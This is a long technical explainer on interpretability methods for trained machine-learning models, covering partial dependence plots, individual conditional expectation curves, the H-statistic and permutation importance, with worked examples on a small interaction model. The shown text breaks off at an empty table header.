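# Partial dependence, permutation importance, SHAP and expected gradients: what each says about a black-box model and how they are related

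## What does it mean to explain a model after it has been trained?

Partial dependence, permutation importance, SHAP and expected gradients are four methods for describing how a trained machine-learning model turns its inputs into predictions. Analysts use them on models that are too large or complex to understand by reading their formulas. The methods measure different things and can rank the same model's inputs in different orders. Understanding why requires a few basic ideas about models and a clear definition of what it means to remove an input.

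### Models, losses and black boxes

Suppose an analyst wants to use people's height and weight to predict how fast they walk. Height and weight are the features, and walking speed is the target. The analyst collects all three numbers for a group of people and runs a learning algorithm on the data. The algorithm searches for a function f that takes a height and a weight and returns a speed close to the recorded one. The function it finds is the fitted model, and the speed that function returns for a person is the prediction.

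We measure how close a prediction is to the truth with a loss, a rule that turns the gap between them into a penalty. Under squared error, a prediction of 1.2 metres per second for someone who walks at 1.5 has a penalty of 0.3 squared, or 0.09. Training makes the average loss small on the collected data, in the hope that it will also be small for new people. After training, f stays fixed, and an explanation is an account of this fixed function.

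Some models need little explaining. If f is a constant plus a multiple of height plus a multiple of weight, the two multipliers fully describe how the prediction depends on each feature. A random forest, by contrast, averages the outputs of many decision trees, each a long chain of yes-or-no splits on the features. A neural network passes the input through many layers of multiplications and non-linear functions. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications (Molnar, 2025, *Methods Overview*), and no human can follow them from start to finish.

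People call such models black boxes, though usually nothing in them is secret. Freiesleben (2022), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, traces the difficulty to how people build them: developers stack simple units, choose the architecture largely by trial and error, and let an automatic procedure set the parameters. Every step aims at accuracy, and no step gives a single parameter a meaning. (Not everyone accepts that this is the price of accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an equally accurate interpretable model always exists.)

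An analyst produces a post hoc explanation after training, without changing the model. Molnar summarises most post hoc methods that work on any model in four steps: sample some data, change it, collect the model's predictions for the changed data, and aggregate them. Partial dependence, permutation importance and SHAP all follow these steps and require only the ability to run f. Expected gradients also requires the model's derivatives, so it suits neural networks but not ordinary random forests, whose output changes in steps and has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

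### Four methods, four questions

For the walking-speed model, partial dependence shows how the average prediction changes with height. We set everyone's height to 150 cm and average the predictions, repeat this at 160 cm and so on, and plot the averages against height. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy the model loses without the correct heights. We shuffle the height column so that each person gets somebody else's height, and record how much the average loss rises.

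SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) explains the prediction for one person at a time. If the model's prediction for her is 0.2 metres per second above the average prediction, SHAP divides that 0.2 between her height and her weight. Expected gradients divides the same kind of difference by following straight lines from other people's data to hers and adding up the model's slope for each feature along the way.

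| Method | What it delivers | Scope | Quantity it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | A curve of average predictions | Global | Prediction |
| Permutation importance | One number per feature | Global | Loss |
| SHAP | One number per feature for each input | Local | Prediction |
| Expected gradients | One number per feature for each input | Local | Prediction, through its gradient |

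People often call all of these outputs "feature importance", which hides differences in what they mean. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, propose sorting the meanings by what would make a feature *un*important. A feature might count as irrelevant because the function f ignores it, because it is statistically unrelated to the target, because dropping it does not reduce accuracy, or because changing it in reality would not change the target. A feature can meet some of these conditions and not others. They conclude that analysts should neither swap methods nor benchmark them against each other unless the methods are known to target the same notion. That seems right, and it means that different rankings from two methods are not enough to show that either method is broken.

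### The choices behind a method

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods, including SHAP and permutation tests, all work by simulating the removal of features. Three choices define each method: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results. The last choice matters because features can be removed singly or in groups, and the number of possible groups doubles with each added feature. Permutation importance only removes one feature at a time from the full set, while SHAP averages over all the groups.

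A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs. Neither can replace the other. For example, weight might matter little across the population but still account for most of an unusual prediction about one very heavy person. An analyst can average local results into a global one, as in the common ranking of features by mean absolute SHAP value, but can't recover the local results from the average.

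An explanation method can also track either the model's predictions or its loss. Tracking predictions doesn't require true outcomes, and it picks up any feature that changes the output, whether or not the change improves accuracy. Tracking the loss requires true outcomes because it measures whether the feature makes predictions more accurate. For example, if a model has learned to rely on a column of pure noise that shifts its predictions a good deal, the column looks influential when we track predictions, but shuffling it on fresh data does not make the model less accurate. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between rankings by mean absolute SHAP value and loss-based measures in *xplainfi*, a software package for importance measures.

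Expected gradients fits this scheme less neatly, because it changes all the features gradually from a starting point instead of deleting some of them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a single prediction among its features, stress that every such method compares the input with some reference, whether the user notices or not. Expected gradients uses a set of inputs drawn from data, called the background distribution, and SHAP commonly draws its replacement values from one too. The survey also cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. With disagreement that large, the choice of settings can affect an explanation as much as the model does.

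### Three ways to remove a feature

Removal is the least obvious of the choices. A fitted model that takes height and weight cannot run on height alone, any more than a formula with a blank in it has a value. Retraining without weight is possible, but it produces a different model, and the aim was to explain this one. So the analyst keeps f and replaces the missing weight with something uninformative. Take five invented people:

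| Person | Height (cm) | Weight (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 48 |
| B | 160 | 60 |
| C | 175 | 72 |
| D | 185 | 85 |
| E | 200 | 100 |

The task is to determine what the model predicts for person E when only the height is known. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to handle the unknown features.

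*Baseline removal* replaces a feature's value with one fixed reference value that the analyst chooses. If the reference is the mean weight of 73 kg, the model runs once, on a person of 200 cm and 73 kg. Many gradient-based tools use zero as the reference, which is harmless for some kinds of data but makes no sense here because nobody weighs 0 kg.

*Marginal removal* draws the replacement weight from everybody's weights, ignoring the height that was kept. The analyst runs the model on a height of 200 cm with weights of 48, 60, 72, 85 and 100 kg in turn, then averages the five predictions.

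*Conditional removal* draws only weights that are plausible for someone 200 cm tall. The table contains just one person of that height, so the analyst has to estimate the spread of weights. A crude estimate includes the next-tallest person and uses 85 and 100 kg. Better estimates need more data or a second statistical model, which makes this approach harder to use in practice.

| Removal | Weights combined with 200 cm | Average weight filled in |
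|---|---|---|
| Baseline (mean) | 73 | 73 |
| Marginal | 48, 60, 72, 85, 100 | 73 |
| Conditional (crude) | 85, 100 | 92.5 |

The averages in the last column show when the choice of removal method doesn't matter. If f is linear, the average prediction depends only on the average weight, so marginal removal gives the same result as a baseline set at the mean. If height and weight were independent, the distribution of weight would be the same at every height, so marginal and conditional removal would give the same result. Fumagalli and colleagues prove both statements in general. For a non-linear model with correlated features, all three methods can give different results.

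Marginal removal has also created a person who is two metres tall and weighs 48 kg. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* (Molnar, 2025) uses almost the same example to show the problem with averaging over correlated features in partial dependence. The model still predicts a speed for this person, because f accepts any pair of numbers. But the training data contained nobody like that, so the training loss never penalised a bad prediction there. Two models with identical accuracy on real people could therefore give very different predictions at 200 cm and 48 kg.

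Extrapolation means evaluating a model at combinations of feature values that the data rarely or never contain. Conditional removal avoids extrapolation if the estimated distribution is good, but it brings information about the kept features into the explanation. Researchers disagree about whether that is a flaw. They often call marginal removal "interventional" and conditional removal "observational".

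### Describing the model and learning about the world

The same plot or ranking can be used for two different aims: to describe what the model does with its inputs, or to learn about the process that produced the data, for example what walking speed is actually related to. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022) call these aims model audit and scientific inference, and criticize current methods for conflating them.

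An example from Raskutti and colleagues shows how much the aims can differ. Suppose two features are always equal, as if the table recorded the same height twice, and the target equals that shared value. One model returns the second feature and ignores the first. Another returns the average of the two. The models make identical, perfect predictions on every input that can occur. But the first feature has no effect in one model and half the weight in the other, and a correct description of the models has to reflect that. In the world, either feature makes the other redundant, and no amount of data on the target could favour one model over the other.

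The right aim depends on who wants the explanation. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) contrast a loan applicant with a cancer biologist. The applicant has been turned down by one bank's model and needs to know what that model responds to, whether or not those responses are sensible. The biologist has fitted a model to gene activity in leukaemia patients to find genes that affect drug response, and would accept any other model that fits equally well. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal removal for the applicant and conditional removal for the biologist.

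Burk and colleagues add an intermediate target, the learning algorithm, for analysts who want to know how heavily models of a given kind rely on a feature when trained on fresh samples. Freiesleben further divides both aims into questions about association and questions about cause. Setting everyone's height to 180 cm is an intervention on the model's input. The resulting change in the average prediction is a causal fact about f, but it does not establish whether growing taller would make anyone walk faster.

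Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that the two aims remain distinct however good the model is. Analysts check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither check tests the mechanism behind the outcomes, so both scores could be perfect even if the model reaches its predictions by a different process. The argument is convincing for claims about mechanism and cause, and Oh and Jin take it no further. It leaves room for more modest claims about which features are associated with the target, which Freiesleben, König and colleagues want to put on a sound statistical basis.

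### A model small enough to check

With a real black box there is no answer key, so it is hard to tell whether a surprising explanation reflects the model or the method. An artificial model avoids the problem. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂,

where the two features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation ρ. The formula is short enough to work out by hand what each method gives.

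The term 2x₁x₂ is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. Raising x₁ by one unit raises the prediction by 1 when x₂ is 0 and by 3 when x₂ is 1, but lowers it by 1 when x₂ is −1. So x₁ has no single effect on the prediction. There is also no obvious way to divide credit for the prediction between the two features. Starting from f(0, 0) = 0, moving either feature alone to 1 gives a prediction of 1, but moving both gives 4. Two of those four units appear only when both features move, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide them between x₁ and x₂.

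The correlation ρ controls how much the choice of removal matters. At the point x₁ = 2, x₂ = −2, the prediction is −8. With ρ = 0, such points are uncommon, but a large sample would contain some. With ρ = 0.9, the two features are almost always close together, and a gap of 4 is about nine standard deviations from the mean gap. Marginal removal ignores the correlation and still gives weight to such points, while conditional removal almost never produces them.

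*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) also traces disagreement between explanations of the same model behaviour to two sources, feature interactions and feature dependence. Here the coefficient 2 sets the strength of the interaction and ρ sets the strength of the dependence, so we can remove either one and see which disagreements remain.

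## What does a partial dependence plot show?

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. Friedman (2001) introduced the plot in *Greedy function approximation* as a way to interpret models built by gradient boosting, a method from the same paper that combines many small decision trees into an accurate model.

### Computing the plot

Suppose the data have n rows, and let rᵢ stand for the values in row i of every feature except feature j. The partial dependence of the model on feature j, at the value z, is

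PD_j(z) = (1/n) × [f(z, r₁) + f(z, r₂) + … + f(z, rₙ)].

In the terms of the previous section, this is marginal removal of every feature except j. A program computes the plot in four steps:

1. Choose k values of the feature, called the grid.
2. Copy the data and overwrite the feature's whole column with the first grid value.
3. Run the model on all n rows of the copy and average the predictions.
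4. Do the same for the other grid values, and plot the k averages against the grid.

This takes k × n predictions. With 20 grid values and 10,000 rows, one plot needs 200,000 predictions, and plots for 50 features need 10 million. Friedman suggested saving time by averaging over a subsample of the rows. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, suggested using a smaller grid of quantiles, such as the nine values that divide the data into tenths. A quantile grid also puts most points where there are data.

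For the running example, f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, take three rows in which x₂ is −1, 0 and 1, and set x₁ to 0, 1 and 2 in turn:

| x₂ in the row | Prediction at x₁ = 0 | Prediction at x₁ = 1 | Prediction at x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The averages lie on the line PD₁(z) = z. The average of z + x₂ + 2zx₂ over the full population is also z, because x₂ has mean zero. The correlation ρ does not affect the result, because the calculation uses only the distribution of x₂ on its own. This is why Friedman preferred marginal to conditional averaging. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), who give this example in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, get the same line at every correlation.

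For some models, the plot is all we need to see a feature's effect. If f is additive in feature j, meaning that it equals g(x_j) plus some function of the other features, the plot is g shifted up or down by a constant. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, prove this for the simplest case, a linear model, where the plot is a straight line whose slope is the feature's coefficient. Friedman adds the multiplicative case, in which f equals g(x_j) times a function h of the other features, so the plot is g times the average of h. This doesn't work if the average of h is zero. For f = 2x₁x₂ with our features, the plot for x₁ is flat at zero, even though changing x₁ changes almost every prediction.

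### Two features at once

The same procedure works for a pair of features. The analyst sets feature j to z and feature k to w in every row, then averages the model's predictions. Repeating this over a grid of values produces a surface, which can be shown as a heat map or contour plot. A grid with 20 values per feature has 400 combinations, so with 10,000 rows a single pair requires 4 million model calls. Fifty features make 1,225 pairs, which require about 4.9 billion calls.

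A joint plot of two features can reveal an interaction that is hidden by averaging in the plots of each feature alone. Friedman trained a model on 13,317 garnets to predict their titanium content from the concentrations of other chemicals. The joint plot for gallium and zirconium showed that the prediction hardly depended on either element when the other was at its lowest level. As one of them increased, the prediction became more sensitive to the other.

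Partial dependence is defined for any set S of features, though we can't draw the surface for more than two or three. We fix the features in S at chosen values and average the model's output over the rest. Marginal SHAP uses this average as its value function v(S). When S contains every feature, there is nothing left to average over, so in the running example the joint partial dependence on x₁ and x₂ is f itself.

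### The curves behind the average

The rows of the table above behave very differently from their average. As x₁ goes from 0 to 2, the prediction falls by 2 in the first row and rises by 6 in the last. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting every row separately. The individual conditional expectation curve for row i is f(z, rᵢ) as a function of z, and the partial dependence plot is the average of these n curves. They cost no extra model calls, since the program has already computed every prediction. (Friedman had suggested drawing a few of them as a check.)

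In the running example, the curve for a row with a given x₂ is a straight line with slope 1 + 2x₂. The slopes average 1, which is the slope of the partial dependence plot. In a standard normal population, about 31% of rows have x₂ below −0.5 and therefore a negative slope, and the middle 90% of slopes run from −2.3 to 4.3. Raising x₁ by one unit therefore raises the prediction by 1 on average, but changes it by a different amount for nearly every row.

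Slopes of opposite sign can cancel completely in a partial dependence plot. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows in which the target rises by 5 per unit of X₂ if a third feature is at least zero, and falls by 5 per unit otherwise. They fitted a gradient boosting model, and its partial dependence plot for X₂ was roughly flat. From that plot alone, a reader would conclude that the model doesn't use X₂, although it is one of the two features that matter most.

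The same thing happened with real data from a depression trial, where the model predicted symptom scores for 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Switching the treatment made no difference to the prediction on average, but it changed individual patients' predicted scores by anything from −3 to +3 points, almost a fifth of the observed range. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug. Goldstein and colleagues make such differences visible by shifting all the curves to start from the same point and colouring them by a second feature that might explain the differences.

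If a feature has no interactions in the model, its curves are parallel, differing only in height. Curves that aren't parallel therefore prove that the model contains an interaction, but the data may not, because a flexible model can fit interactions to noise. Goldstein and colleagues use a line-up to check whether the data contain the interaction too. They generate 19 artificial datasets from a model without the interaction, retrain on each, and hide the real plot among the 19 resulting ones. A viewer would have a one in twenty chance of picking out the real plot by luck. The treatment plot from the depression trial was easy to pick out, while a plot of acidity from a model of wine quality was much harder.

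They also mark each curve with a dot at the row's actual feature value. Predictions far from the dot may be extrapolations, which is why some analysts prefer accumulated local effects plots.

The spread of the curves also determines how precisely a sample estimates the average. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues show in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) that the sampling variance of the plot at z is the variance of the curves at z divided by the number of rows, n. In the running example, the predictions at x₁ = 1 have a standard deviation of 3, so the standard error is 0.3 with 100 rows and 0.03 with 10,000. Centring the plot by subtracting its mean removes this error for a feature without interactions, because the curves are parallel and differ only in height.

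Two more errors arise if the plot is supposed to describe the true relationship and not just the model. The model may be systematically wrong, and it would have come out differently with other training data. In simulations by Heiß and colleagues, averaging over the same rows that trained the model added negligible bias, and having more rows usually mattered more. Measures based on the loss are much more sensitive to whether they are computed on training rows.

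### Turning the plot into a score

A flatter plot suggests a less important feature. Greenwell and colleagues measure a feature's importance by the standard deviation of the plot's values over the grid. For a categorical feature, they divide the range of the values by four, which gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

They checked the score on a linear target, 1 + 3X₁ − 5X₂ plus a little noise, with both features uniform between 0 and 1. The ratio of the two features' scores should be 5/3, or about 1.67, and the estimate was 1.65. In a harder test, five of ten features affected the target, two of them only through a joint term, 10 sin(πx₁x₂). The score ranked all five above the irrelevant ones for a neural network, while two older scores based on the network's weights did not.

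That success depended on where the features were centred. Both features in the joint term were positive, so changing one changed the average prediction, which the plots showed. In our running example, the features are centred at zero. The plots for x₁ and x₂ are the lines x₁ and x₂, so each feature scores 1 if we weight the grid by the data. Both scores would still be 1 if we deleted the interaction or made it ten times stronger. For the same reason, X₂ in the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues would score close to zero.

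The score also depends on the grid. Evenly spaced values from −3 to 3 would raise both scores in the running example to about 1.7, because rare extreme values would count as much as common ones. Greenwell and colleagues warn that outliers can distort the score and suggest more robust measures of spread. A low score means only that the average prediction changes little, so it is a poor reason to drop a feature unless the individual curves are also flat.

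### Measuring what the plots leave out

We can check how much the plots miss by adding them together and comparing the sum with the model. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) did this for neural networks on five datasets in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*. They also compared the sum of the plots with sums of curves fitted directly to the network's predictions. For a model of bicycle rentals, the two were about equally accurate, with typical errors of 0.94 and 0.92. For a model of loan scores, the sum of the plots was far less accurate, with an error of 3.85 against about 1.7. If all features were independent, no sum of single-feature curves could have a lower squared error than the sum of the plots, so a gap this large is evidence of dependence between the features.

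The H-statistic makes a similar comparison for a single pair of features. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, start from the fact that if features j and k do not interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of their two separate plots, once we have centred all three to have mean zero. H² is the share of the joint function's variance that the sum fails to capture:

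H² = average of [PD_jk − PD_j − PD_k]² / average of [PD_jk]²,

where both averages run over the rows of the data. In the running example with ρ = 0, the joint function is f and the separate plots are x₁ and x₂. What remains in the numerator is 2x₁x₂, with variance 4. The variance of f is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so H² = 4/6 = 2/3. Two thirds of the variation in the predictions is missing from the two plots. Friedman and Popescu define similar statistics for one feature against all the others together, and for interactions that need three features.

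H² is easy to misread because it is a ratio. If the interaction stays at 2x₁x₂ but the rest of the model changes to 10x₁ + 10x₂, H² falls from 0.67 to 0.02. *REPID* (2022) concludes that the pair with the highest H need not have the strongest interaction.

The opposite error happens when the denominator is tiny. Greenwell and colleagues fitted a gradient boosting model to their ten-feature test, and H ranked two pairs of irrelevant features above the only real interaction. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) reproduces the problem and explains that the joint function of two irrelevant features hardly varies, so even a slight interaction accounts for a large share of that variation. Leaving out the denominator removed most of the false alarms. Friedman and Popescu had anticipated this problem. They advised analysts who only care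 about influential interactions to divide by the variance of the whole model, and that seems the better default for ranking pairs.

It is also unclear how large H must be to matter. With independent features, H² lies between 0 and 1, but *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that H can exceed 1 in general and has no agreed thresholds for a weak or strong interaction. Friedman and Popescu propose retraining the model many times on artificial data without interactions to see what values of H arise by chance. This takes a lot of computation for a large model. Even computing H once takes n² model calls for n rows, because the program evaluates the joint function at every row by averaging over all the rows. Analysts therefore often use a random subsample, which makes the estimate unstable.

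### Faster computation for tree models

Friedman's original paper used a shortcut to compute partial dependence for models built from decision trees. A decision tree divides the possible inputs into boxes, called leaves, and gives one constant prediction in each. To find the partial dependence at x₁ = z, the program walks down the tree from the top. At a split on x₁, it follows the branch that fits z. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights each by the fraction of training rows that went that way. This gives a weighted average of the leaf values without going through the data again.

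The weights can be wrong because the fraction at each split comes from the rows that reached it, and earlier splits, perhaps on x₁ itself, have already selected those rows. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, show that when features are correlated, the shortcut can give different results for two trees with identical predictions, and that more data may not remove the error. In 33 of the 96 datasets they tested, the shortcut and exact computation differed by more than 30% on the importance of at least one leading component of the model. The scikit-learn library offers both the shortcut, called "recursion", and the exact method, called "brute".

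Liu and colleagues' algorithm, FastPD, computes the exact average over the data. A leaf contributes to the partial dependence on a set S of features only if the fixed values of those features fall inside the leaf's box. Its contribution is then the leaf's constant times the fraction of background rows whose features outside S fall inside the box. That fraction doesn't depend on the fixed values, so the program can count the rows once, store the fractions, and look them up for every new point. With n background rows and m points to evaluate, the work grows with n + m instead of n × m. On 8,000 rows and a model of 20 small trees, the direct method took almost four hours to compute the partial dependence functions for every set of features, while FastPD took 1.26 seconds.

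Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, speed up the calculation further by treating each path from the top of a tree to a leaf separately. They tested the methods on a fraud-detection dataset with 472,432 rows and 397 features, plotting every feature at 100 grid values. They estimate that scikit-learn's exact method would take 19 hours. FastPD took 99 seconds and WOODELF++ took about 15.

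This speed makes it practical to compute the plot at every value where any tree splits on the feature. A tree model's predictions change only at those values, so the plot includes even narrow spikes. For the transaction amount in the fraud data, 66 such points reproduced the curve exactly, while 100 evenly spaced points misplaced its jumps.

More importantly, the program can compute interactions of every order for every row. In a small example from Liu and colleagues, the average prediction is 5, fixing x₁ gives 10, fixing x₂ gives 3, and fixing both gives 12. Fixing x₁ adds 5 and fixing x₂ subtracts 2, so without an interaction, fixing both would give 5 + 5 − 2 = 8. The remaining 4 is the interaction. Wettenstein and colleagues computed all such terms for the fraud data in under five minutes, and they estimate that FastPD would need more than a million years. An analyst can also use the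 same partial dependence functions to get marginal SHAP values with almost no extra computation, and to compute the H-statistic on all rows instead of a subsample.

Neural networks have no leaves to count, so computing their partial dependence still requires all those model calls. An analyst can instead train a tree model to imitate the network and explain the tree model, as Liu and colleagues point out, but the plots then also contain the tree model's errors in imitating the network.

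## What does permutation importance measure?

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts after we shuffle one feature's column. Unlike a partial dependence plot, it includes the effect of every interaction that involves the feature.

### Breiman's score for random forests

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced both permutation importance and the random forest. Each tree in a forest trains on a random resample of the rows, which leaves out about 37% of them. The left-out rows, called out-of-bag rows, serve as test data for that tree. To score a feature, Breiman shuffled its values among each tree's out-of-bag rows, used the tree to predict the class of those rows, and then assigned each row the class predicted most often across trees. The score is the percentage by which the forest's error rate rises.

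In one of his examples, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate. A forest trained on that vote alone had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest trained on all 16.

In a diabetes dataset, the scores were a poorer guide to what each feature adds. The eighth feature had the second-highest score, but adding it to a forest that already had the top feature only cut the error from 29.7% to 29.4%, because the two features carry some of the same information. Breiman gives the extreme case of two identical, informative features. A forest uses each about equally often, so both get the same score, although either would be enough alone. The score measures how much a given model depends on a feature, not how well a model refitted without it would do.

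### The same score for any model

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the idea to any fixed model. Let x be a row of feature values with outcome y, and let x′ be the same row with feature j replaced by an independent draw, such as the value from another randomly chosen row. Then

score = average loss of f(x′) against y − average loss of f(x) against y.

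The replacement has the same distribution as the real values of feature j, but it contains no information about the row's outcome or its other features. This is marginal removal of a single feature. A program estimates the score in four steps:

1. Run the model on the test rows and compute the average loss.
2. Shuffle feature j's column, leaving the outcomes and the other columns in place.
3. Run the model on the shuffled rows and compute the average loss again.
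4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, average the shuffled losses, and subtract the original loss.

Fisher and colleagues mostly divide the two losses instead of subtracting them. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means the loss doubles. The choice matters when comparing datasets. If shuffling raises the loss from 1 to 11, the difference is 10 and the ratio is 11. If the outcomes are noisier and shuffling raises the loss from 10 to 20, the difference is still 10 but the ratio is only 2.

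A tiny example shows why one shuffle isn't enough. Take three rows of the running example, f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, and suppose the outcomes equal the predictions exactly, so that the original loss is zero. Only two shuffles of x₁ give every row a new value:

| Row (x₁, x₂) | Outcome | Prediction, shuffle A | Squared error | Prediction, shuffle B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 9 | −2 | 36 |
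| (0, −1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | | 4.7 | | 12.7 |

With the same model and the same rows, the score is 4.7 or 12.7 depending on the shuffle, and the average of the two is 8.7. Because the score varies between shuffles, the lecture slides *Interpretable Machine Learning* recommend averaging over repetitions, and plot the 5% and 95% quantiles of the repeated scores as error bars. More shuffles reduce only the randomness from shuffling. The score from a small test set is still uncertain because its rows are a sample.

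Fisher and colleagues avoid shuffling by pairing each row with the feature value of every other row, as the two shuffles in the table do together. An ordinary shuffle leaves one row with its own value on average, which multiplies the expected score by (n − 1)/n. This makes the score a third too small with three rows and 0.01% too small with 10,000.

Using all pairs of 10,000 rows takes about 100 million model calls per feature. Alternatively, splitting the rows into halves and swapping the feature's values between them takes only one call per row. Ten ordinary shuffles for each of 50 features take 5 million calls, half as many as the 50 partial dependence plots in the previous section.

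### Why the score is twice a variance

When we hold every other feature fixed and let feature j vary over its distribution, the predictions have some variance. If the features are independent, averaging this variance over the values of the other features gives the total effect variance of feature j, which includes its main effect and all of its interactions. *MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) uses a standardised version, the total Sobol index, which is the total effect variance divided by the variance of the outcome.

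In the running example with ρ = 0, fixing x₂ turns the model into a straight line in x₁ with slope 1 + 2x₂. The variance along that line is (1 + 2x₂)², which averages 5 over x₂, with 1 from the main effect of x₁ and 4 from the interaction. By symmetry, x₂ also has a total effect variance of 5. The two add up to 10, more than the predictions' variance of 6, because both include the interaction's full contribution of 4.

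Permutation importance equals twice this quantity when the loss is squared error, the features are independent, and the model is the true conditional mean, meaning that f(x) is the average outcome for rows with features x.

1. Write the outcome as y = f(x) + e, where the noise e averages zero at every x. The original loss is the average of e².
2. After the replacement, the error is y − f(x′) = e + [f(x) − f(x′)]. When we square this and average, the cross term vanishes because e averages zero. The score is therefore the average of [f(x) − f(x′)]².
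3. Hold the other features fixed. Since the features are independent, f(x) and f(x′) are now two independent draws from the same distribution. The average squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance.
4. Averaging over the other features gives twice the total effect variance.

The factor of two appears because both the real value and its replacement vary. For example, a coin marked +1 and −1 has variance 1. Two flips differ by 2 half the time, so their average squared difference is 2.

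The permutation score for x₁ in the running example is therefore 10 when ρ = 0. Making the interaction ten times stronger would raise this score to 802 but would not change the score based on partial dependence.

### The running example with correlated features

Steps 1 and 2 of the proof don't require independence, so we can also find the score when x₁ and x₂ are correlated. Replacing x₁ by x₁′ changes the prediction by (x₁′ − x₁)(1 + 2x₂). Squaring and averaging gives one term for the replacement and one for the real value:

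- The replacement is independent of x₂, so it contributes 1 × 5 = 5.
- The real value contributes the average of x₁²(1 + 2x₂)². For correlated normal features, x₁²x₂² averages 1 + 2ρ², so this term is 1 + 4(1 + 2ρ²) = 5 + 8ρ².

The cross term is zero because x₁′ has mean zero and is independent of everything else. The score is 10 + 8ρ², which rises to about 16.5 at ρ = 0.9. When ρ is high, large values of x₁ tend to occur with large values of x₂, where the slope is often steep, so the real value of x₁ affects the prediction more.

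Without the interaction, ρ would have no effect. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) proves that if the true conditional mean is additive, the score is twice the variance of the feature's own term, even when the features are correlated. This assumes the model is exactly right everywhere. A real model has to extrapolate to the unusual rows that shuffling creates, so some analysts use conditional permutation to avoid them.

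### Averaging the predictions first

We can remove the factor of two by averaging the model's predictions over many replacement values before computing the loss. Step 3 of the proof then compares f(x) with the mean of its distribution instead of with a second random draw. The average squared distance from the mean is one variance, so this variant gives the total effect variance. In the running example, it gives 5 + 8ρ², which is 5 when ρ = 0. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) uses this version because it is easier to compare with partial dependence and SHAP.

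Users of random forests may get either version without knowing it. Bénard and colleagues examined the code of four popular packages and worked out what their scores converge to as the data grow:

- scikit-learn shuffles the test rows and runs the whole forest on them. The limit is twice the total effect variance if the features are independent.
- The R package ranger computes the rise in loss separately for each tree on its out-of-bag rows, then averages over the trees. This has the same limit.
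- One option in the R package randomForestSRC shuffles separately for each tree but averages the trees' predictions before computing the loss. Each row's final prediction thus averages over many replacement values, and the limit is one times the total effect variance.

A good forest for the running example would give x₁ a score of about 10 in the first two packages and about 5 in the third. This difference doesn't change the ranking when features are independent, but when they are correlated, the two versions converge to different quantities and can rank the features differently.

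The fourth package, randomForest, computes the score tree by tree and divides it by the standard deviation of the differences in loss. Bénard and colleagues consider the division questionable because an irrelevant feature has a standard deviation close to zero, and dividing by it could produce a high score.

### How the score depends on the outcomes and the model

No real model exactly equals the true conditional mean. To see the effect of this error, we can split the model into f = A + T, where A is the average prediction over feature j with the other features held fixed, and T is everything feature j adds. If the features are independent, the total effect variance of feature j is the average of T².

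The original squared error is (y − A)² − 2(y − A)T + T². After the replacement, T becomes T′, which has the same average square. But T′ is unrelated to y and averages zero, so the middle term disappears. The score is therefore 2 × the average of (y − A)T. Only the part of the outcome that really depends on feature j contributes to this average. If we call that part T*, then

score = 2 × average of T × T*.

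If the model is correct, T = T* and we recover the identity. Otherwise, the score depends on how well the feature's effect in the model matches its effect on the outcome. The variant that averages predictions first equals the same expression minus the average of T².

The table applies these formulas to four models, with true outcomes equal to x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ plus noise. The features are independent with variance 1, and x₃ is unrelated to the outcomes. The last column gives the ordinary score when we use the model's own predictions in place of the outcomes.

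| Fitted model | Feature | Score | Averaging predictions first | Score without true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
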